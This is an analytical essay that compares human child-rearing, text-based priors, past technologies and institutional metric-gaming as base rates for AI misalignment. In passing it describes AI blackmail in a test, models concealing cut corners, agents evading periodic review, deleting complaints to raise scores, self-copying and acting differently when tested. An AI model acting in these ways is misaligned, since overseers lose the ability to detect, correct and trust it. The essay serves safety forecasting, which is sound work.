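*Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* describes one way psychologists test what children do when they think nobody is watching. An adult puts a toy under a cover or behind the child's back, tells the child not to look, and then leaves the room or turns away. Afterwards the adult asks, "Did you peek?" The researchers know which children peeked, so they can count how many of them lie about it.

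Children of two and three tell spontaneous lies in the test. Few parents set out to teach lying, so toddlers probably work it out for themselves once they have some idea of what an adult did and didn't see. *Truthful but Misleading* summarises research in which older children were left alone with a chance to look up the answer to a quiz question. Between the ages of 6 and 11, fewer children cheated as they got older, and lying did not become more common. In another study, of 108 children, those aged 11 to 16 lied less than those aged 8 to 10. The older group was about as good as the younger one at hiding what they weren't supposed to know, which suggests that lack of skill was not why they lied less.

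This is encouraging for the comparison with child-rearing, because a bad habit that appears without anyone teaching it seems to become less common while adults are correcting it. But the samples were small and Western, and the children were also maturing in other ways. The test also depends on the child believing that the adult can't find out, so it would be much less informative about an AI agent that suspected its developers were recording everything it did.

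### Drives that no developer has installed

Byrnes disputes the assumption, made in comparisons with child-rearing, that a good upbringing would affect an AI much as it affects a child. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises his theory that the brain has two interacting systems. A learning subsystem starts out much like an untrained network and picks up knowledge and habits from experience. A steering subsystem, which is mostly hardwired, supplies the goals and rewards that shape this learning. On this account, scolding can teach a child because the child was born with a dislike of being scolded.

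Byrnes suggests in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that two inborn rewards produce much of human decency. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend is thinking about you, and he believes it develops into pride, honesty and respect for social norms. He also thinks both rewards reverse toward enemies, so people enjoy an enemy's suffering and like to provoke fights. Neuroscientists have not confirmed this theory of how the brain works.

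In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes applies the same reasoning to the suggestion that developers should raise an AI in a loving family. People have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, sometimes with terrible injuries, and raising a rock with love would not change it. He quotes Yudkowsky's example of a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Loving parents would not change that goal, because nothing in the machine would respond to love as a child does. A reply to *Nature < Nurture for AIs* adds that family life does not become training data until something turns its events into rewards, as inborn drives do in children.

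Post-training often uses the ratings of human judges, so developers could say they already reward approval, but the resemblance is only partial. A rating reaches the network only after someone has looked at the reply, whereas a child can feel ashamed just imagining what its mother would say. If Byrnes is right, this is why the human drive is useful even when nobody is watching. Training on ratings might produce something similar inside a network, or it might produce a system that cares about approval only when someone is there to give it.

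The objection also gives some reason for hope, because developers don't have to copy every human drive. Byrnes would leave out the ones that make people enjoy cruelty. He thinks this is probably feasible, although he expects side effects and says some good and bad drives may be inseparable.

Byrnes also doubts that the effects of childhood last. Parents often shape a child's behaviour while the child lives with them, but the grown child may move to a distant city and adopt whatever habits suit life there. Consistent with this, Polderman and colleagues found that the estimated effect of shared upbringing falls after adolescence. An AI that kept learning after release might similarly drift from what its developers taught it. Byrnes treats this as only a starting point, because people from different cultures keep different ideas of a good life, and an AI might act irreversibly before its early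 training wore off.

### When nobody can stop them

Parents control a child's food, money and movements for years, so a child with bad intentions can usually do only limited harm. By the time that control ends, the child lives among people who are about as strong and can call the police. Almost all our evidence about how people turn out therefore comes from people whom others could stop.

Byrnes wrote a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, both of whom represent his own views. The pessimist thinks that much human honesty depends on imagining getting caught. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures the shame of being found out. An AI system vastly more capable than its overseers could make plans that were practically impossible to discover, and might then have nothing to restrain it. The pessimist adds that people with unchecked power over others tend to start behaving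 badly.

The optimist replies that people also behave well out of pride. Some care how they would look to Jesus, or to a cartoon character, even though a cartoon character could never catch them misbehaving. The optimist also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. Byrnes doesn't say which side is right.

Many people believe that unchecked power makes adults behave worse, but a proverb and one prime minister aren't enough to establish a base rate. Powerful people may also behave badly partly because ruthless people are more likely to seek power. Sanz-García and colleagues found higher rates of psychopathy in samples from organisations than among students or the general public, and they cite a survey in which managers had more psychopathic traits than other workers. If this selection were the whole explanation,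 an AI that never sought its position might handle power better than the human record suggests. But if power itself makes people behave worse, the average human record is too optimistic a guide to very powerful systems.

Parenthood is a common human relationship in which the strong look after the weak. In the essay *What can we learn from parent-child alignment for AI*, a father writes that when his children's interests conflict with his own, he would usually decide in their favour. The essay compares the AI to the parent and humanity to the child, reversing the usual roles. The comparison suggests that an agent can have great power over others and still care about them. But the father believes that evolution gave parents this concern, so developers would have to find another source for it in AI. He also acknowledges that some parents neglect or abuse their children anyway.

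### What a model might inherit from text

Human writing is one possible source of prior beliefs about how trained AI systems will behave. Harry Law argues for it in *Alignment By Default?*, an April 2026 essay from the Cosmos Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Law accepts this as a statement about possible minds but thinks it is misleading about language models, because they become capable by learning to predict what people write.

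To continue a moral argument convincingly, a network has to represent which considerations people treat as important. It also has to learn that a promise binds the speaker, that someone accused is expected to answer, and that people who make excuses admit there was a standard to meet. Law thinks that what words mean depends on how people use them, so a network can't learn the language well without absorbing much of this. He calls the result a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do and what they consider reasonable. Post-training then selects from conduct the network already represents. He concludes that we should, by default, expect such systems to be partially aligned.

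He cites some evidence that human patterns do carry over. In one study, pretrained models predicted people's decisions better than post-trained models did, by a ratio of nearly ten to one, in strategic games where the same players met repeatedly and could retaliate. Post-trained models did better in single-round games. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found patterns of activity inside one model that correspond to human emotions. When they strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model used blackmail more often in a test. They traced these patterns largely to pretraining.

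Both findings support the claim about text, but neither shows that what the models learned is good. The games included human retaliation, and the desperation came with human misconduct. Law accepts this, and writes that models "inherit all of us". He interprets the faults in current models, such as cutting corners and concealing it, as what people do when they have too much work and too little supervision. He therefore expects some familiar remedies, such as better review and incentives, to help.

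A network that can predict every kind of person may have no stable character of its own, just as an actor who can play a saint and a murderer equally well isn't necessarily a saint. Law replies that such a network has still learned the distinctions that post-training relies on. This is a good reason to expect post-training to be easier than it would be with a mind that knew nothing of human norms, but a weaker reason to expect the chosen character to persist, especially since Law notes that a small amount of further training can remove the effects of post-training.

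### Changing the text and measuring the conduct

The best way to find out whether text affects a model's behaviour is to change the text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with four language models of 6.9 billion weights each. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents described AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

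The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model itself. The invented documents covered the situations in one set of questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other set, which tests whether the effect extends beyond the situations the documents covered. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action, meaning the one its developers would not want.

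| Text used in pretraining | Questions the documents covered | Questions they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Web text with most mentions of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9 | 6 |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it carried over fully to the new questions. The documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate only slightly on the questions they covered and had no effect on the others. The stronger evidence that gloomy writing about AI does harm comes from the model trained on very little of it.

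These results support Law's claim that pretraining influences conduct, but they give less support to his expectation of partial alignment by default. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so a rate of 45 per cent after training on ordinary web text is close to chance. The model trained on little text about AI did better, which may mean that human writing in general encourages good conduct while writing about AI works against it. If so, a model's conduct depends less on what it learns about people than on what it learns about the character it is supposed to play.

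The benefit of the good examples survived some post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training on conversations and on pairs of better and worse replies. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one. They suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make such conduct easier to remove in post-training.

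Choosing between two written options is very different from working alone on a real task, and these models were too weak to be tested on that. Their post-training also left out reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts at tasks and which leading developers now rely on heavily.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, fills part of the gap. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and the third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, and gave them no safety training.

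On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On most tests of conversation, the version trained on text about aligned AI and the version trained on text about misaligned AI behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. The three versions' average scores did not differ significantly on agent tests, some of which offered a chance to cheat on impossible coding problems.

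The OpenAI researchers suggest that both kinds of document may have helped by drawing the model's attention to AI misbehaviour. They also say that such documents might just make a model better at noticing when it is being tested. They tried only one kind of document, at one stage of training, so other texts might have more lasting effects. The experiment suggests that the influence of a few hundred thousand documents fades as the tests become more like real work. It doesn't show whether the influence of human writing as a whole also fades, since all three versions had already learned from it.

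### What kind of minority to expect

The figures on crime, psychopathy and lying describe learners with human drives. They apply to an AI system only if something in the system plays the same role as those drives. Human text might play that role, and the experiment by Tice and colleagues is the best evidence that text can influence which action a model chooses. The twin studies, which are evidence about rearing, give developers little reason to think that imitating good parents would be enough to make an AI system behave well.

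If text does supply a substitute, the human record supports a fairly hopeful prior. Most people behave tolerably well, including most of those who had ordinary parents, and a system with broadly human dispositions would probably do what its developers wanted, which is enough to call it safe by default. But a forecaster who relies on this class should also expect a dangerous minority, because 1 to 5 per cent of adults seem to have little concern for anyone else, and a small share of people commit most violence. The prior would be less hopeful for a system that nobody could stop.

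If training a system is like raising a child, most systems will turn out well and a few will turn out badly. Suppose developers train 50 systems independently, each with a 1.2 per cent chance of having something like a psychopath's disposition. The chance that at least one of them has it is 45 per cent, or 90 per cent if the rate is 4.5 per cent. Developers would therefore have to examine every new system, however well the earlier ones had behaved.

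If models instead take their conduct from text, all of them have learned from both honest and dishonest people. Dangerous conduct would then be a small part of what every model does, and it would appear in situations where a person might also behave badly. Testing one model after another would not find a safe one, so developers would do better to look for the situations that bring out the bad conduct. The bad conduct could also be more widespread than that of a single dishonest employee, because a company may run thousands of copies of the same model, and all of them may encounter the same situation.

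## Past software and technologies

Past technologies are the most reassuring of the candidate classes because people have a long record of correcting faults in them. If thousands of copies of an AI model share a fault, the developer can correct them all with one change, as software companies do with updates and carmakers do more slowly with recalls. People have feared many inventions, and some inventions killed large numbers of people before anyone made them safer. But none has ended humanity, and engineers have usually worked out what went wrong and changed the design. The journalist Derek Thompson sums up the resulting view that AI will probably "fit inside the grooves dug by previous generations of technology".

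### Estimating a rate from no disasters

A forecaster who wants the chance that an invention will end humanity has no disasters to count. Dividing zero by the number of past inventions gives a rate of zero, but ten harmless inventions don't guarantee that the eleventh will be harmless. Statisticians deal with this by starting from a prior over the possible rates. A common choice is the Beta distribution, whose two settings a and b work as if the forecaster had already seen a disasters and b harmless cases. After k disasters in n real cases, the estimate becomes

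(a + k) / (a + b + n).

If a and b are both 0.5, the estimate after n harmless inventions is 0.5 / (n + 1), which is 4.5 per cent for ten inventions and 0.6 per cent for 80.

The estimate therefore depends on what counts as a case. Nuclear weapons could count as one case, for example, or the fission bomb and the hydrogen bomb could count as two. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions, picked those he could imagine causing a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, and applied the formula to them. When he counted each invention separately, the chance that a threatening invention causes extinction within 50 years was 0.61 per cent. Grouping similar inventions into categories raised it to 5 per cent. He got his highest figure, 6.33 per cent, by using the share of today's emerging technologies that attract plausible claims of extinction risk to estimate how many past inventions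 would have seemed dangerous. The formula implies about 81, 9 and 7 cases for the three estimates respectively.

The estimate also depends on the prior. After ten harmless cases, a forecaster who began by treating every rate as equally likely (a = b = 1) estimates a rate of 8.3 per cent. Another who began at 1 per cent, and gave that belief as much weight as ten cases, estimates 0.5 per cent.

Freitas-Groff also calculated how high the rate could be before a clean record became very surprising. If each invention has a probability r of causing extinction, the chance of n harmless ones in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 1 per cent gives

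r = 1 − 0.01^(1/n).

His answers run from 5.5 to 48.7 per cent. With only seven cases, history can't confidently rule out a rate of one in three.

He has doubts about all these figures because his list of threatening inventions is subjective and, with no extinctions to count, the estimates depend heavily on a prior that starts at 50 per cent. They also leave out the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived, so he expects them to be too high and suggests treating them as a rough upper bound. Because they count only extinctions, they are weak evidence about learned dispositions.

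### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

Survivorship bias occurs when the cases that went badly drop out of the record. Nobody can observe a technology that killed every observer, so any civilisation that looks back at its own history will find that no invention has ended it.

If 1,000 planets each invent ten dangerous technologies, and each invention has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, about 349 planets would survive. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, about 990 would. Historians on every surviving planet would find that no past technology had killed everyone, so they couldn't infer from that record alone whether the risk had been high or low. Freitas-Groff notes a related effect, that people may tend to find themselves in worlds where natural risks such as asteroids are low.

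Some people would reply that our survival is still evidence, because it was more likely if the technologies were fairly safe. With ten cases, the dispute makes little difference. Survival was 99 per cent likely at the lower rate and 35 per cent likely at the higher one, so counting it in full would shift the odds by a factor of less than three. With 80 cases, the factor would be more than 4,000, and a forecaster would need to decide whether survival counts.

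Smaller disasters give better evidence than extinctions because people survive to record them. If inventions often came close to killing everyone, we would expect some accident to have killed a tenth of humanity, and none has. This is a good reason to think that survivorship bias isn't hiding a high risk of extinction from ordinary technologies. It is less persuasive for an AI agent that could plan, because such an agent might avoid causing small disasters until it could cause a large one.

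Survivorship bias also affects everyday impressions of technology. Someone who judges inventions by the ones still in use leaves out hydrogen airships and radium tonics, which people gave up because they were dangerous. A fair reference class has to include products that failed.

### Faults in cars, drugs and meat

Product defects are much more common than extinctions, so forecasters can count them. Freitas-Groff collected the following figures for the United States.

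| What he counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Car models that makers recalled within 50 years of production | 58.5% |
| Car models recalled for a fault that could kill | 8.2% |
| New drugs with a safety problem that emerged after approval | 32% |
| New drugs that makers withdrew for safety reasons | 1.35% |
| Meat recalled, by weight | 0.021% |

His weighted average for a serious defect, which also includes much lower estimates of the risk of death, is 2.29 per cent. This average mixes estimates for different units, a problem that also arises with AI agents. More than half of car models have a recall at some point, while he puts the chance that a defect in a given component kills the car's owner at about 3 in a billion. The second figure relies on his assumption that a recalled part with a potentially fatal fault has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone.

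He considers this class among the least informative he looked at. It is hard to say which car defects correspond to catastrophic defects in an AI system. Recalls also depend on how much a society cares about safety. The share of cars with reported defects has risen over the years, apparently because standards became stricter, so a high recall rate can be a sign that the system for correcting defects works. He thinks the death figures may be too low for AI, since ordinary products are less threatening than advanced AI systems and easier to monitor.

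Even so, these are the closest thing to a base rate for products made with ordinary care. Companies that test their products still sell many with serious faults, but people usually discover them in time to prevent a disaster. The faults still have to be corrected after they are discovered, and about a quarter of the cars on American roads are under a recall notice.

### AI as a normal technology

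The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a detailed case for this class in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool, think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They count even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal. Electric power did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners first had to reorganise their buildings around production lines.

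Slow adoption gives people time to find faults. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, the owner would shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. They accept that a system might behave well in tests and badly once it has power, but regard this as an engineering problem. Developers can examine the system's internals, and other AI systems can help to detect deception. Narayanan and Kapoor would also put much of the defence outside the model, by monitoring what it does, limiting what it can access and stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.

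They also claim that AI risk has no useful reference class, so any probability of catastrophe is only a personal judgement. This seems odd in an essay that relies on past technologies throughout. The two positions are compatible if the history of technology shows how institutions adopt and correct new tools but can't be used to estimate the rate of catastrophe. In that case, though, it can't be used to show that the rate is low either.

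The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply by forecasters who expect AI to begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. They agree that monitoring and access limits are valuable while AI systems are close to human ability, but doubt that these measures would work on much more capable systems. Ordinary computer security is based on the assumptions that attackers have limited resources and that a user's own software, such as a spam filter, isn't working against the user. Spy agencies can't make such assumptions about their staff, so they protect their computers and also try to make sure that no employee is working for the other side. On this view, developers of very capable agents would also need to know what goals their agents have.

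The AI Futures Project also doubts that companies test as carefully as the paperclip story assumes. In 2025 the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update that, according to the reply, nobody had tested. The company briefly took it down, and millions of people kept using it after it returned. This is good evidence against relying on careful testing before release. But the fault was obvious and the company responded quickly. Faults in ordinary technologies are usually corrected this way.

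Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to do when the probability is unclear. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might show whether it is. They contrast it with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from not knowing how events will unfold. The AI Futures Project rejects this distinction. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, and the middle half of forecasts on the site Metaculus range from 16 to 40 per cent for the chance of one before 2050.

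In the same reply, the AI Futures Project cites a dispute that the economist Tyler Cowen described in early March 2020. People he called "growthers" extrapolated the spread of the new coronavirus and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" thought that very bad outcomes were unlikely because the world rarely changes fast. The growthers were right, but the AI Futures Project acknowledges that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing, so one example can't show that alarm is usually justified. The dispute does show how much a forecast can depend on the reference class, since grouping the virus with other alarming news stories gave people a reason for calm, while grouping it with contagious viruses already spreading between countries would have given them a reason for concern.

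### Whether "AI is different" can be tested

In 2026 a critic of arguments for AI risk objected that the reply "AI is different" can be used to dismiss any evidence, which makes it a poor basis for a forecast. If someone cites a base rate, the reply is that a sufficiently capable AI would fall outside the reference class. If they mention an obstacle, such as slow institutions, the reply is that the AI would be capable enough to get around it. If they point to well-behaved present systems, the reply is that the claim is about future ones. The critic added that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so predictions about an unprecedented system from argument alone deserve even less confidence.

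A known mechanism may justify departing from the historical record. Electricity and television never did the work of lawyers, but this doesn't show that AI can't, because it is much clearer how an AI system would do that work. An argument from mechanism may still be wrong, and people can check it only if its proponents explain how AI differs from earlier technologies.

The complaint also applies to the normal-technology view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that opposing worldviews can each seem almost true by definition to the people who hold them. If "normal" covers every technology that people eventually adapt to, almost nothing AI does could refute the thesis. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* raises this worry about an interview in which Narayanan seems to expect AI systems that could make most of a chief executive's big decisions.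 Such a system would be very different from the past technologies in the reference class, even if companies took decades to adopt it.

Each side can avoid the problem by saying in advance what would count against its view. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If both predictions clearly failed, their case would be weaker. Someone who thinks AI is different because agents will resist correction could predict that weaker agents will sometimes resist when they have a reason and an opportunity. If careful tests of increasingly capable agents never found such resistance, that person should be less worried but not fully reassured, since an agent might recognise the tests.

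### Faults without aims

Ordinary software has faults but no learned aims. If a payroll program overpays staff every February, the error doesn't serve any aim of the program, and the program won't try to hide it from the accountants. We can therefore learn a lot from the technology class about how quickly people correct faults, but very little about what a trained system will try to do.

A developer can't treat a safeguard's past success against random software faults as a base rate for catching an agent that knows how the checks work. Suppose a bank reviews payments on nine days out of ten. It will catch about 90 per cent of the mistakes that a program makes at random. But an agent that wanted to divert money and had worked out the schedule could wait for the days without reviews, and the bank would catch none of its transfers.

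Automated trading is an example of successful correction. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within an hour. Narayanan and Kapoor say that high-speed trading programs probably contributed, and that the crash led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. Share prices are public, so everyone could see that something had gone wrong, and the markets still worked well enough afterwards for regulators to change the rules.

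The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, whose flaws were discovered only after hospitals had started using it. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests. But one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting a diagnosis the doctor had already made. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Nobody had programmed it to mislead the testers, but it passed the tests for a reason that no longer held when doctors needed a warning. Hospitals could discover this because they knew which patients had developed sepsis.

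Narayanan and Kapoor use social media to show how efforts to correct a technology's harms can stall. After a car crash, investigators can usually trace the cause, and a bad car damages its maker's reputation at once. The harm that recommendation algorithms do is much harder to establish, and regulators have been slow to act. Even when harm was visible, companies have often needed outside pressure to address it. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking firms neglected safety while other people were harmed, and they changed when regulation held them responsible. Mature industries therefore owe their good records partly to regulation, so those records may overstate what ordinary care achieves in a new industry.

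### When the technology record favours safety

Past technologies support a hopeful prior for faults that show up in normal use, that people can trace to the system, and that don't stop people from repairing it. For example, the shop's refund agent will probably pay some customers the wrong amount, but the customers or the accountants will notice, and an engineer will correct it. "Safe by default" is a reasonable verdict for such errors, although, judging by the product figures, the developer should expect quite a few.

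The record is less helpful if the agent deletes complaints to improve its score, because this removes some of the evidence that would reveal the fault. An engineer could still find the fault by comparing the complaints file with customers' emails. It would be even harder to correct if the agent behaved well whenever it detected a test.

If the agent copied itself to computers that the shop didn't control, updating the original would no longer correct every copy. Engineers have made most technologies safe by learning from failures, including fatal ones. This works only if people survive the failure and still control the technology afterwards. The AI Futures Project fears that with AI we may get "exactly one chance". The history of boilers and aircraft can't show whether that fear is justified, because those machines can't act to prevent their own repair. Organisations can resist correction,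 because the people in them know what inspectors look for and sometimes have good reasons to hide it.

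## Institutions run on metrics

Governments and owners can't watch everyone who works for them, so they often judge a school by its test results, a hospital by its waiting times and a bank branch by the accounts it opens. They reward good figures and punish bad ones. AI training is similar in that it changes a model to improve its score, sometimes in ways nobody asked for.

This class also differs from evolution and animal breeding because the people being measured can know the goal behind the metric. Teachers whose jobs depend on test results know that the government wants children to learn. If they game the results anyway, an agent can understand a goal and still pursue the score.

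### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The economist Charles Goodhart stated his law while analysing why British governments had failed to control inflation by targeting the money supply. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) quotes him as saying that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for ...". It tends to collapse because people change their conduct when they know the data will be used to control them.

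Suppose 20 of a city's 100 schools teach well, and 16 of those 20 get high test scores. Of the 80 ordinary schools, 8 get high scores. Two-thirds of the high-scoring schools then teach well, so scores are a useful guide for parents. Now suppose the city starts paying for high scores, and 24 more ordinary schools get them by drilling pupils on old exam papers. Only a third of the high-scoring schools now teach well, so scores are a much weaker guide for parents, even though nobody has falsified them.

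The American social scientist Donald Campbell wrote in the 1970s that the more people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will tend to distort the process it was supposed to monitor. Goodhart's law is about a number losing its meaning, and Campbell's adds that the work itself may get worse. The schools that drilled their pupils made the scores less informative, and if they made time for the drills by dropping science, they also gave the children a worse education.

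Both laws describe tendencies without specifying how often a metric goes wrong or how much harm it does, so neither can serve as a base rate.

### How effort moves to the measured task

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. A simplified version shows how rewarding one task can reduce the work done on another.

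A teacher spends t extra hours a week on skills that the test covers and u extra hours on skills it leaves out, such as writing long essays. She gets satisfaction worth 6 units from each hour of either, and the school pays a bonus of b for each hour of tested work. The hours also tire her, and time spent on one task makes the other more tiring. She chooses t and u to maximise

6(t + u) + bt − (½t² + ½u² + ½tu).

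Setting the derivatives to zero gives t = 4 + 4b/3 and u = 4 − 2b/3, as long as u is not negative. The table shows what happens as the bonus grows. The last column assumes that her pupils need both kinds of skill, so the value of her work to them is t multiplied by u.

| Bonus (b) | Tested work (t) | Untested work (u) | Total hours | Value if pupils need both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
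| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

A small bonus helps the pupils because the teacher works harder and neglects little. With a large bonus, her extra work does nothing for them, although the test results keep rising. If every hour were equally valuable whatever she spent it on, each increase in the bonus would help. The school can't tell from the results alone which of these situations it is in.

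Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when some important work is hard to measure, an employer may do best to offer only weak rewards for the work that is easy to measure. Measuring more things doesn't fully solve the problem. As Bevan and Hood summarise the model, a few good measures leave gaps, a larger set of poor measures is unreliable, and both allow serious gaming.

### Cases that researchers could count

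Chicago's public schools are one of the few places where researchers have estimated how common outright cheating is. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt used several years of pupils' answers to each question on a multiple-choice test to look for teachers and administrators who had changed answers or given pupils the right ones.

Jacob and Levitt looked for two warning signs. The first was a class whose scores jumped one year and then rose unusually little, or fell, the next. The second was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same unlikely run of them. Either can happen by chance, but in honest classes the two are nearly unrelated. Among the classes with the most suspicious answers, far more showed the first sign than the pattern in ordinary classes predicted, and Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating. They estimated that 3.4 to 5.6 per cent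 of classrooms cheated on at least one of four tests in a given year, depending on where they set the thresholds.

The true rate is probably higher. When Jacob and Levitt simulated cheating in real data by changing six answers for half the pupils in a class, their method caught it less than 60 per cent of the time. They also didn't count teachers who filled in blank answers at random, though this seemed to be common. But cheating probably did occur in the classes they identified. When the city let them retest more than 100 classrooms under supervision in 2002, the classes they most suspected lost over half of that year's gain in reading, while classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept theirs.

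The cheating rate also responded to incentives. From 1996 the city put schools on probation if too few pupils reached the national standard in reading, and it stopped promoting pupils who scored badly. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in average or better ones. A forecaster therefore can't treat 5 per cent as a fixed rate for teachers, because the same people cheat more when bad scores have worse consequences.

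In 2001 the government began publishing star ratings for health service organisations in England, based mainly on a few key targets. Managers of poorly rated organisations could lose their jobs. One target was for ambulances to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some ambulance trusts (the local public bodies that run the service) managed only 40 per cent. By 2003 even the worst reported nearly 70 per cent.

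Inspectors found that a third of the trusts had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes. In such a trust's records, the number of calls jumped at eight minutes and dropped immediately afterwards, which suggests that staff had been changing the times of calls that narrowly missed the target. Hospitals gamed their own targets too. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until the emergency department was confident it could see them within four hours of their coming in. According to official figures for 2004–05, 96 per cent of emergency patients were seen within the four-hour limit, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey said they had been.

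Like the teacher who neglected essay-writing, one hospital neglected work that had no target. It met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

The American bank Wells Fargo gave its branch staff demanding sales targets, and many of them opened accounts for customers who had not asked for them. The bank's own review, published in 2017, found about 3.5 million potentially unauthorised accounts among roughly 165 million opened since 2009.

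These cases give very different rates, partly because they count different things.

| Case | Unit | Share with gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago schools | One test in one classroom | 1.1–2.1% |
| Chicago schools | One classroom in one year, any of four tests | 3.4–5.6% |
| Wells Fargo | Accounts, potentially unauthorised | About 2% |
| English hospitals, spot check of waiting lists | Hospital trusts with deliberate misreporting | 3 of 41, or 7% |
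| English ambulances | Ambulance trusts with "corrected" times | About 33% |

A larger unit contains more people who might cheat. If 30 people in each ambulance trust could alter the times, and each independently had a 1.3 per cent chance of doing so, about a third of trusts would contain at least one who did. Ambulance staff may therefore have been at least as honest as Chicago's teachers.

Instances of cheating are probably not independent here, and the same goes for AI agents. A Chicago class that had cheated on three of the four tests was about 50 times as likely to cheat on the remaining one as a class with no other cheating. This suggests that some classrooms were consistently willing to cheat and the others mostly weren't.

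### Targets that did what was wanted

English hospitals also provide good evidence that targets can work. In 2000 the longest permitted wait for planned hospital treatment was 18 months, and the government set out to cut it in stages to six months by the end of 2005. Scotland had a similar health service but did not adopt the English system of published results and penalties. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, used this difference to estimate the effect of the policy as

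(England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before).

Subtracting the Scottish change removes whatever affected both countries equally. The comparison could still mislead if something else changed only in England, such as faster growth in health spending, so they also had to account for resources. They estimated that the policy cut the number of people waiting more than six months by about 20 per cent, and the number waiting a year or more by close to 60 per cent.

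That study could not show whether hospitals had neglected other work to achieve this. A later study, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), looked for such neglect. The average wait had fallen by 13 days, and hospitals were giving planned treatment to more patients. The researchers found no apparent reduction in emergency care and no decline in quality on the measures they examined. Some hospitals had manipulated their waiting lists by suspending or removing patients, but this did not seem to have harmed anyone's health on those measures.

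A target can do a lot of good even when people game it. Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018) quotes a study of the four-hour limit in emergency departments, the same limit that led hospitals to keep patients outside in ambulances. The limit cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. It also distorted medical decisions by leading doctors to admit more patients for expensive inpatient care. Yet deaths among these patients fell by 14 per cent, and the researchers thought the shorter waits were probably the reason.

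Targets probably worked well here because patients and the government mostly wanted shorter waits, so the measure left out less of what they cared about. English hospitals were closer to the case in the teacher's example where every extra hour helps.

### Why famous failures cannot give a rate

Books and articles about bad metrics often collect dozens of stories like the one about Wells Fargo. Suppose organisations adopt 1,000 targets and 50 go badly wrong. Failures make good stories, so writers describe 40 of them, but only 10 of the 950 targets that worked tolerably well. A reader who relied on those accounts would put the failure rate at 80 per cent, when it is actually 5 per cent.

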